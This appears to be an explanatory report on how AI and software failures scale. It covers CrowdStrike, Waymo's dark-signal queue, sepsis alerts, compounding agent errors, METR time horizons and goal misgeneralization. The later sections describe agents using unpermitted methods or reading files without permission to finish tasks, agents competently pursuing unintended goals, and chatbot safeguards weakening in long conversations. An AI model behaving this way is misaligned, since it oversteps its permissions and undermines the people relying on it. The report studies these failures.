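In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a new type of detection rule to its Falcon security software. The definition listed 21 values for a rule to check, but Falcon's code supplied only 20. For months this did no harm, because every rule of this type had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard accepts any value, so Falcon never looked for the missing one. The 12 automated test cases also used wildcards there. A separate program that checked new rules did not catch the mismatch because it was written as if Falcon would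 receive all 21 values.

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its Falcon security software a rule that required a particular value in the 21st position of a list. Falcon tried to read that value, went past the end of the list and crashed. Because this part of Falcon runs in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed too. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

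The error rate jumped from zero to nearly 100% on machines that used the new rule, and because there were so many copies, one mistake caused millions of crashes. As with Ariane 5, a general measure of unfamiliarity would hardly have helped, since the new file differed from earlier ones mainly in that one position. The software engineers' view explains why the fault appeared when it did, and the fourth view explains why the damage was so large.

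### When people cannot keep up

Many AI systems ask a person for help when they are unsure. This works well if requests are rare, but a change in conditions can make thousands of copies ask at once. The simplest mathematical model of a queue shows how quickly delays can grow:

average time in system = 1/(capacity − arrivals)

The time covers both waiting and being helped. Capacity is the number of requests the staff can handle in an hour, and arrivals is the number that come in. For a capacity of 60 an hour, the formula gives:

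| Requests an hour | Calculation | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1/30 of an hour | 2 minutes |
| 54 | 1/6 of an hour | 10 minutes |
| 59 | 1 hour | 60 minutes |

Going from 30 requests to 54 adds eight minutes, and the next five requests add 50 minutes. The requests are no harder, and the staff work at the same speed throughout.

The formula assumes that one helper handles requests in order, that requests arrive randomly and independently, and that the time each takes follows a particular probability distribution. It gives a long-run average. At 59 requests an hour, the queue would take days to build up to a 60-minute delay, so a short burst at that rate causes shorter delays than the table shows. A large team with one shared queue can get closer to full capacity than a single helper before delays become long, but its delays then rise more sharply.

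When requests arrive faster than staff can handle them, the average wait keeps growing instead of stabilizing. If 90 requests arrive each hour and staff handle 60, the backlog grows by 30 an hour. After two hours, 60 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait about an hour. Even if arrivals then fall back to 30 an hour, delays will continue for another two hours while staff clear the backlog.

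#### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. But a car would sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it could proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when it operated on a smaller scale, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. On 20 December, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

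In a later filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) said it had detected some dark signals by noon and had no notable problems at them for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars sat at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition. In more than 96% of these, the car drove on by itself. Not all of the stops were at dark signals, and ordinary traffic caused some of them.

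The city's account shows the effects on other people. According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A stopped Waymo car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Another was in the way soon after 2:20 pm, when more fire engines were due at the substation where the power cut began, so some of the trouble came well before the surge in requests.

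Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service. This is consistent with a backlog, although the cars were also still driving back to their depots through the affected area. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, noted that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the company's system treats each car separately.

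The chance that a problem went unresolved in time rose sharply, but there is little sign that the cars became worse at recognising dark signals. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The loss per stopped car probably rose as well, because the fire department received 58% more calls than on an average day and a blocked road was more likely to delay an emergency crew.

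Each car was in a situation its developers had planned for, but the number of cars in that situation at the same time was new. Testing a single car would not have revealed this problem. A company could look for it by simulating the whole fleet and its support staff in a power cut.

Outsiders cannot apply the queue formula to Waymo because they do not know the arrival rate. Waymo's *Advice, not control* reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. But Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered a US senator's questions disclosed how often their assistants intervene.

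#### Sepsis alerts in the first wave of COVID-19

Nurses can face a similar overload. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and many US hospitals use a program called the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff about patients at risk. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts before and after each health system admitted its first COVID-19 patient.

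| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | −35% |
| Share of patients with an alert each day | 9% | 21% | more than doubled |
| Alerts a day | 953 | 1,363 | +43% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many healthier patients and left a sicker group. This can explain only part of the change. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the remaining ones would have produced the same 953 alerts, or 14% of 6,634. The hospitals must also have had more patients whom the model scored as high-risk for alerts to reach 1,363. Those patients may have been truly at risk, or the model may have scored patients with a new disease too high.

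Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so we cannot use their figures to choose between these explanations. The number of alerts per patient clearly jumped, which increased the work of checking them. This could raise the chance that an error goes uncaught, because a nurse with more alerts has less time for each, but the researchers did not measure missed errors or harm to patients.

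The alerts increased from 911 a day in the week after the first case to 1,504 a day four weeks later. After nurses complained of too many alerts, the University of Michigan's hospital paused them altogether in April 2020, which also stopped any correct warnings. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only a limited number of alerts.

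### Actions that cannot be undone

When a fault does steady damage until someone stops it, the total damage is roughly the damage per hour multiplied by the number of hours it runs. A pricing error that costs a shop £1,000 an hour will cost £1,000 if the staff catch it after an hour and £24,000 if they catch it after a day. Faster detection helps much less when one action does all the damage. A hospital can correct a wrong dose on a screen, but the correction may come too late once a patient has received the drug.

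Connections between systems can make an action harder to reverse. Iyer (2026), in *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, notes that one team may restore its own program after another team's software has already acted on that program's bad output. The second team then has to find and correct everything that followed.

One of Iyer's examples is Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It used simple arithmetic rather than a learned model. The government divided a person's annual income evenly across the year and treated the average as what the person had actually earned each fortnight. Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose their job and correctly report no income while claiming benefits. Their average would be A$1,000 a fortnight, so they would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight without work.

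An average like this does no harm in a report on national incomes, but in Robodebt the government used it to demand money, and the scheme raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts. The government later agreed to refund what people had paid, but refunds could not undo the distress of people who had lived for years with a false debt.

Iyer also compared how well ordinary software teams, mixed teams, and teams that build AI agents would detect, contain and report a set of imagined failures. Typical coverage declined steadily from the first kind of team to the third. But serious failures that nobody was responsible for appeared only among the teams that build agents, mostly where other teams' software relied on the agents' output. Iyer calculated these results from stated assumptions and did not observe real teams. The main result assumes that nobody is responsible for the boundary between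 teams, and it disappears if someone is.

### Why a software failure can be easier to end

Software owners can often detect a fault, withdraw the change that caused it, and go back to a version that worked while the failure is still happening, whereas a seawall cannot be raised in the middle of a storm. CrowdStrike sent out the faulty file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report*. Computers that connected after the withdrawal were unaffected.

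The damage lasted much longer than the fault, because a company can undo an update quickly only if the affected computers can still receive another one. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* explained that a computer that kept crashing could not stay online to receive the corrected file, so its owner had to apply a workaround. It took until 29 July, ten days after the update, for about 99% of the affected type of Falcon installations to be back online.

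CrowdStrike now releases new rules in stages, starting with a small group of computers and moving to the next group only if no problems appear. If the first group had contained 1% of the 8.5 million machines, the faulty rule would have crashed only about 85,000. Staged release reduces the number of copies that fail together, but it doesn't make the software more reliable.

Releasing an update in stages works best for catching faults that appear quickly and often. The CrowdStrike fault crashed a computer the next time Windows reported a certain kind of activity, so even a small first group would probably have revealed it. If a fault instead affects one computer in 10,000 each day, a first group of 1,000 computers has only about a 10% chance of revealing it within a day, and a group of 10,000 has about a 63% chance. A fault that takes months to appear could get through every stage.

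Staged release also doesn't protect against changes in the outside world. San Francisco's power cut affected every Waymo car in the area, however carefully the company had released its software. A company needs to detect such events early and have a way to reduce the load. Waymo says it now has alerts for a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as having a power cut, which lets cars there proceed with fewer requests. This shortens the queue but removes some human checks when the roads are unusually disorderly.

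All these measures depend on someone noticing the problem. An outage is easy to notice, but an AI service can keep answering on time while its answers get worse. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) calls this silent degradation. One example is a bank's credit model that is applied to a new group of customers. It still scores every application promptly, but its estimates of who will repay become less accurate. UK regulators require banks to decide how much disruption to an important service they can tolerate. A bank that defines disruption as time offline would record no disruption in this case.

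This can be worse than an outage. Suppose the model handles 1,000 loan applications a day. If it goes offline for a day, 1,000 people wait until tomorrow. If it stays online but makes 20 extra wrong decisions a day for six months, about 3,600 people wrongly get or are refused a loan. The daily harm is small and may grow only gradually, but it accumulates because nobody stops it.

Shelby recommends that firms monitor the kinds of inputs a model receives and how well its estimates match later results, and decide in advance how much inaccuracy counts as failure. For loans, results may take months or years, so changes in the inputs may be the only early sign of failure. In a case like the yoghurt pots, there would be no such sign.

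Shelby also wants firms to plan what they will use when a model fails. A second service that runs on the same provider's model would have the same faults. A bank could return to human loan officers instead, but their capacity is limited. If the bank has kept enough staff for 200 applications a day and 1,000 arrive, the backlog grows by 800 a day.

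## Whether errors accumulate over long runs

A credit model judges each loan application separately, so a wrong decision on Monday does not change the applications that arrive on Tuesday. An AI agent carries out a task by taking one action after another, so a mistake can affect the steps that follow. If a coding agent deletes the wrong file at step 12, it has to do the rest of the job without that file. Its own mistake has then taken it outside the conditions it was tested in, even though nothing else has changed.

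On the gradual view, a small mistake puts the agent in slightly unfamiliar conditions, where it errs slightly more often, much as image classifiers do under mild blur. On the threshold view, the agent works well until a mistake puts it in conditions it can't handle, and nearly every step after that goes wrong. On both views, how much errors accumulate depends heavily on whether the agent can recover.

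### The arithmetic of many steps

Suppose each step succeeds with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing *t* steps is then *p*ᵗ. An agent that is 99% reliable per step completes 100 steps about 37% of the time, while one that is 99.9% reliable does so about 90% of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula around to find the number of steps *H* at which the chance of success falls to *s*:

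*H* = ln(*s*)/ln(*p*)

By this calculation, an agent has about a 50% chance of completing 7 steps if each step is 90% reliable, 69 steps at 99% and 693 steps at 99.9%. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to the reliability of each step, but it lets the agent manage a task ten times as long.

In practice an agent may notice a mistake and correct it. The next table gives the average number of steps an agent spends off course if it has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step. The columns differ only in how quickly the agent recovers.

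| Steps in the run | Recovers after one step | Recovers after ten steps on average | Never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 1 | 8.4 | 37 |
| 200 | 2 | 17 | 114 |

If the agent never recovers, doubling the length of a short run nearly quadruples the number of steps it spends off course. This growth slows in very long runs, because the agent cannot spend more steps off course than the run contains. If the agent usually recovers within ten steps, doubling a 100-step run only roughly doubles the number of steps off course.

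### Copying an expert

Developers often train robots by imitation. They record what an expert does in many situations and train a policy, a rule for choosing actions, to do the same. In 2010 Ross and Bagnell proved a limit on how badly such a policy can do, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state as

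*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π\*) + *T*²ε

Here *J* is the expected total cost of a run, π is the learned policy, π\* is the expert's policy, and *T* is the number of steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the chance that the learner chooses a different action from the expert, measured in the situations the expert encounters.

The square comes from multiplying the chance that the learner departs from what the expert would do by the loss that can follow. Over *T* steps, the chance of a departure is at most about *T*ε. The learner may then reach situations the expert never demonstrated, where its error rate could be much higher than ε. It can lose up to 1 on each remaining step, or up to *T* in total. The extra loss is therefore at most *T*ε × *T*. This is a worst case, but in some problems the extra loss does grow with the square of the run's length.

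Ross and colleagues saw the effect in two video games. In a kart-racing game on a track floating in space, a program trained to copy a human driver kept falling off. Training it on more of the human's laps did not help, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained few examples of recovering from a mistake. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The program trained to copy the expert often ended up right against an obstacle and got stuck, because it had never seen the expert in that position.

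Their solution, called DAgger, trains the learner on the situations it gets itself into:

1. The developer trains a first policy on the expert's own runs.
2. The learner plays, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken.
3. The developer adds these labels to all the earlier data, trains a new policy and repeats the process.

After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off the track. With enough rounds and data, and some assumptions about the training method, the limit becomes

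*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π\*) + *uT*ε + a constant

where ε now refers to situations that the learners reach during training. The new quantity *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, *u* stays small however long the run is, and the extra cost grows roughly in proportion to *T*. If a wrong action is irreversible, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the square returns. Practice at recovering helps a kart near the edge of the track, but it can't help a real car that has already gone over a cliff.

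Errors can also grow exponentially. Suppose a robot arm is a distance *d* from its intended path, and each step multiplies that distance by *a* and adds a new error *e*. If the arm starts on the path, its distance after *T* steps is

*d* = *e*(*a*ᵀ − 1)/(*a* − 1)

With a new error of 1 mm per step, the arm is about 10 mm off after 100 steps if *a* is 0.9. If *a* is 1, the errors add up to 100 mm. If *a* is 1.1, the formula gives about 138 metres, but the arm would hit something long before then. The value of *a* depends on the machine and on how the policy responds when the arm is off its path. A policy that overcorrects can push *a* above 1 even if the arm would have settled by itself.

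Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie proved in 2025 that this problem can be unavoidable when actions are continuous, like the angle of a joint. Even in systems where disturbances die away, a smooth, deterministic policy that learns only from an expert's data can make errors exponentially larger than its errors on that data. More varied demonstrations or less simple policies can avoid this. Foster, Block and Misra had shown in 2024, however, that the number of demonstrations a learner needs does not have to grow with the length of a run, provided that the total penalty for a run has a fixed limit and the learner's set of possible policies includes the expert's and is not too complex.

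### Language models and their earlier mistakes

A language model normally rereads its earlier answers before giving the next one, so its mistakes become part of its input. Sinha and colleagues designed a simple task to measure the effect. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning.

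All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of a flawless run fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken about 69 turns. Accuracy on individual turns was falling as the run went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline was not simply the result of early mistakes making later totals wrong.

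The decline could have come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two effects, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even with an error-free history, so length contributed to the decline. It fell further as the researchers inserted more errors. They call this effect of errors self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to continue a series of mistakes with more mistakes.

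Larger models performed better over long runs. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the earlier turns contained no errors, but they still got worse as the share of earlier turns with errors rose.

Models trained to reason before answering were much less affected. At turn 100, the "thinking" versions of Qwen3 were about as accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Removing the history also reduced the problem in ordinary models, but asking them to check their own work did not fully solve it.

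The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If errors were independent and equally likely at each step, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 9,750 steps, and Gemini's about one in 540.

These models all date from 2025, and adding numbers is much simpler than most work. An agent fixing a program cannot ignore its earlier changes, because the program now contains them. Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning in more realistic tests, such as shopping on a simulated website. But their main measure gives no credit for correcting a mistake, so it may understate how well agents do on tasks where they can undo mistakes.

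### The dispute over long puzzles

A small constant error rate can produce a pattern similar to the collapse on Tower of Hanoi puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*, which looked like a threshold. This could happen if, for example, a model made a mistake on 1% of moves, whatever the size of the tower, and any mistake ruined the solution.

| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
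| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |

Someone who plotted these chances against the number of disks might conclude that the model loses the ability to reason at around seven disks, even though its error rate per move never changes.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) blamed the models' failures on their output limits. In what it called a preliminary test, it avoided those limits by asking for a short program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi. Several of the models succeeded with very high accuracy. This shows that they knew the method, but not that they could carry out all 32,767 moves without a mistake. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that some of the original puzzles had no solution, so no model could have passed them.

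The original researchers replied that the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, where the solutions were well within the output limits. The first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within roughly the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten. They also dropped towers of more than 12 disks from the experiment.

Even so, these failures do not show that reasoning breaks down past a threshold. Sinha and colleagues think the models had the right plan but failed to carry it out, since they followed it for many moves before going wrong. The position of the first mistake also doesn't show whether that mistake made later ones more likely.

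### A half-life for AI agents

Most real tasks do not divide neatly into steps, so researchers measure their length in time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the research organisation METR, introduced the time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes at a stated success rate. Length here means the time a skilled person would need, though the agent may be much faster. METR fits a curve to an agent's results on tasks of many lengths to find the lengths at which predicted success is 50% and 80%.

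METR excludes tasks that split into independent pieces, such as 1,000 separate maths problems. It prefers tasks like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem, so early mistakes can affect later work.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

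*S*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

where *h* is the 50% horizon. This is the same rule as radioactive decay, so *h* is a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The hypothesis also fixes the ratio between the two horizons: the 80% horizon must be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, of the 50% horizon.

The measured ratios are lower. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet figures are the ones Ord used, and the Claude Opus 4.5 figures come from METR's older set of tasks, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 80% figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is approximate because it comes from a percentage change that METR published.

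| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the failure rate is constant | Measured 80% horizon | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 3 h 52 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |

Ord considered the first result close enough to 0.32, given the uncertainty. The newer models' results are much further from 0.32. These models fail more short tasks than a constant rate would predict from their performance on long ones.

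Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, exp[−(*t*/λ)^κ]. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1, falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. κ was below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and about 0.37 for people. Hamilton read this as good news, because an agent that gets through the early part of a task would become less and less likely to fail. Ord accepted this analysis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and gave up the constant rate.

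However, Ord had already mentioned in a footnote to the original paper that some tasks may be easier than others of the same length. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 10 hours on the other half, so its failure rate is constant within each task. Averaged over both kinds, its 50% horizon is about 43 minutes and its 80% horizon about 7 minutes, a ratio of 0.17. The failure rate appears to fall because nearly all of the agent's successes on long tasks come from the easier kind.

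METR's results suggest that tasks differ in this way. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on about a third, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on each attempt at these tasks, six attempts at one task would all succeed only once in 64 times.

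Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves like METR's cannot rule out a failure rate that rises during each task, however precisely METR measures them. Repeated attempts at the same task give more information. Two attempts at a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one attempt at a similar two-hour task if the failure rate is constant, and less risk if the rate rises during each task. Zhao therefore compared how often two attempts at a task both succeeded with how often single attempts at longer tasks succeeded.

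The comparison suggested a rising failure rate for all five leading models on METR's older tasks, and for nine out of ten on the newer set. When Zhao used only the newer tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, it suggested a rising rate for none of the ten. No model showed clear evidence of a falling rate in the main analyses.

These results depend on assumptions that METR's data cannot confirm, such as that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. A two-hour task may also be more than twice as difficult for a model as a one-hour task, which would look the same as a rising failure rate. Neither Hamilton's optimistic reading nor the opposite claim, that agents get worse during a long run, has been proven.

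### How reliable the longest horizons are

The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon also depends heavily on a few easy tasks. METR (2026) recalculated Opus 4.6's results as if it had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours, which would raise the ratio from about 0.10 to more than 0.22. The 50% horizon fell despite the added successes because the few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope too gently.

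METR estimates that correcting for errors in the human times would reduce Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to about 7 hours 38 minutes and raise its 80% horizon to 1 hour 16 minutes, or 0.17 of the 50% horizon. It considers this correction very uncertain.

METR has few long tasks. Its newer set has 31 that take people eight hours or more, but METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. On the newer set, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

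A horizon in one kind of work also does not carry over to another. The tasks are mostly in software, and METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work in which an agent must use a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models have poor vision.

The uncertainty is greatest at the high success rates that many users need. Ord notes that Hamilton's curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve, although the two fit the data about equally well. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

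### What would settle the question

METR's success rates measure only whether agents complete tasks. To find out whether errors accumulate, researchers would need to grade each step and record its position in the run and whether the agent had already made an error. If later steps go wrong more often even in runs with no earlier errors, the length of the run is a problem in itself. If the error rate rises only after a mistake, earlier errors are leading to later ones. A small rise would fit the gradual view, and a jump to nearly 100% would fit the threshold view. If the rate returns to normal once the agent has corrected the mistake, errors need not accumulate.

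Simply comparing steps with and without an earlier error would be misleading, because hard tasks produce more errors throughout. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of steps in half of its tasks and 10% in the other half, and no error changes the chance of another. Across all tasks, it will still err on about 9% of steps that follow an error and about 5% of those that don't.

Researchers can avoid this by inserting errors at random into copies of the same run, as Sinha and colleagues did with their running totals. Zhao suggests combining this method with repeated attempts at the same task, cut off at several lengths. For realistic work, graders would also have to record which errors the agent could still undo.

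## Whether safe behaviour gives way before ability does

An agent whose errors accumulate will often fail to finish its task, which can limit the damage. Developers also rely on agents to refuse harmful requests, keep to their permissions and work towards the intended goal. If unfamiliar conditions weaken this restraint but leave an agent's ability intact, it can do more harm than one that has stopped working properly.

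Suppose an agent with access to a company's accounts could make an improper payment of £100,000. The expected loss per task is the chance that the agent tries, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries, multiplied by £100,000. The following figures are invented.

| Conditions | Chance it tries | Chance it succeeds | Expected loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 0.1% | 90% | £90 |
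| New, and ability collapses | 10% | 1% | £100 |
| New, and ability mostly survives | 10% | 80% | £8,000 |

In both of the new conditions, the agent tries the harmful action 100 times as often as before. The expected loss hardly changes if the agent's ability has collapsed, but is nearly 90 times as large if its ability has mostly survived. This comparison applies only to harm that takes skill, and some harm doesn't, since a program that controls a patient's breathing can kill through incompetence.

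### The agent that ran past the coin

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system stays competent in new conditions but pursues something other than what its developers intended. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. One used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin.

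The researchers trained a neural network to play by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that it takes rewarded actions more often. The network earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. A computer generated the levels, so the obstacles varied widely, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

After training, the agent played these levels competently. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, running to the end had earned the same points as running to the coin, so the rewards did not distinguish between the two goals.

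A developer who tested the agent on thousands of new levels would have found nothing wrong if the coin was always in its usual place. As with Ariane 5, the one change that mattered was easy to overlook, because moving the coin alters only a small part of the image.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by two conditions. The agent earns little of the intended reward in the new setting, and on average

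p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

Here τ is the sequence of situations and actions in a run. The left side is the probability of that sequence if the agent is pursuing some reward, averaged over the rewards it might be pursuing. The right side is its probability if the agent is following some rule that serves no particular goal. A run that avoids every enemy on the way to the far wall is much more likely under the first assumption, but a run in which the character jumps on the spot may not be. To check the definition, the researchers calculated both probabilities for a simple grid world.

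Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the developer's instructions are correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes it from goal misspecification, in which the developer rewards the wrong thing. The CoinRun agent earned points only for getting the coin, which was what the researchers wanted it to do.

When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent went for the coin far more often, and more variation helped further. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that another training method also worked, in which the agent continued learning on levels with moved coins but received no information about rewards there.

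A little variety is not always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner. The agents did better as the region grew, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

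### Worse than doing nothing

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of failure in a single agent. The agent moved around a simulated landscape and had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from game to game. It gained points for a correct sphere and lost points for a wrong one. During training, it learned to follow a partner that always visited them in the right order.

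The researchers first turned the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck in one place and did nothing coherent. They then restored the view and replaced the partner with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent found its way around the obstacles as skilfully as before, but it kept following the partner from one wrong sphere to the next, even though it could observe its score falling. It scored lower than an agent that stood still or moved at random, which would usually have scored 0 or 1.

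Greater ability can make the problem worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that predicts the results of its actions and chooses the action whose result it rates highest. If the ratings are wrong, better predictions help the agent reach the wrong result more reliably. Training that would fix an incompetent agent could therefore make this one more harmful.

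One objection is that these worlds are small and artificial. Langosco and colleagues created the link between the coin and the wall, so they knew which link to break. Chatbot developers don't have a list of every such coincidence in their training data. Shah and colleagues partly answer the objection, because other researchers had built the sphere-visiting agent for a different purpose. They also found a mild case in Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. They gave it ten examples of sums with two unknown numbers, in which the model asked the user for each unknown before answering. It then asked "What's 6?" when they gave it 6 + 2.

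That question wastes a few seconds. The experiments show that both large and small models can remain capable while pursuing a goal other than the intended one, but they cannot show how often this happens in deployed systems or how much harm it does.

### Why restraint may cover fewer situations

A language model gets most of its abilities from an enormous range of text in many languages, subjects and styles. Developers then train it further on examples of how to behave, such as which requests to refuse and when to ask permission, but this safety training normally uses far fewer examples. Suppose a model can work in 50 languages, on 200 subjects and in five settings, from a short question to a week-long task with access to other software, for a total of 50,000 combinations. If the safety examples cover 2,000 of them, safe behaviour in the other 96% depends on how well the model generalises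 from those examples.

Nobody trains a model on every combination of language, subject and setting, either for ability or for safe behaviour. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests in English may well refuse them in Portuguese too. Uneven training coverage is a reason to check for gaps in safe behaviour, but it does not prove that they exist.

Agents also get more feedback about ability than about restraint. If a coding agent makes a mistake, the program may crash, which gives the agent a chance to fix it. But if the agent reads a file without permission, the program usually runs just as well, and unless someone has set up a check, the agent sees only that its task is going well.

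Training an agent to be more capable can also weaken its safe behaviour. Developers reward agents for persisting with difficult tasks, but an agent that has tried every permitted method can persist only by trying one that isn't permitted. If the scorer checks only the final answer, it rewards the agent for succeeding whether or not the method was permitted.

### Long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short, common exchanges and can weaken as a conversation gets longer. The company published it that August, after cases in which people had used ChatGPT during acute crises. For example, ChatGPT might correctly direct someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicide, but after many messages it might eventually give an answer that breaks the company's rules. OpenAI attributed this to parts of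 the safety training degrading as the exchange grows. It gave no figures for how often this happened or how long the conversations were.

OpenAI later reported that an updated version of GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable even in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder. The share of answers that met the company's standards rose from 77% to 91% for suicide-related conversations and from 50% to 97% for emotional dependency. External experts reviewed more than 1,800 answers and found 39% to 52% fewer problematic ones from GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. In May of the following year, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced changes to help ChatGPT notice risk that emerges gradually.

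The meaning of "95% reliable" depends on what OpenAI counted. If it counted long conversations, 5% of them contain a bad answer. If it counted individual answers and the failures are independent, a conversation with 20 sensitive answers has a 64% chance of containing at least one bad answer.

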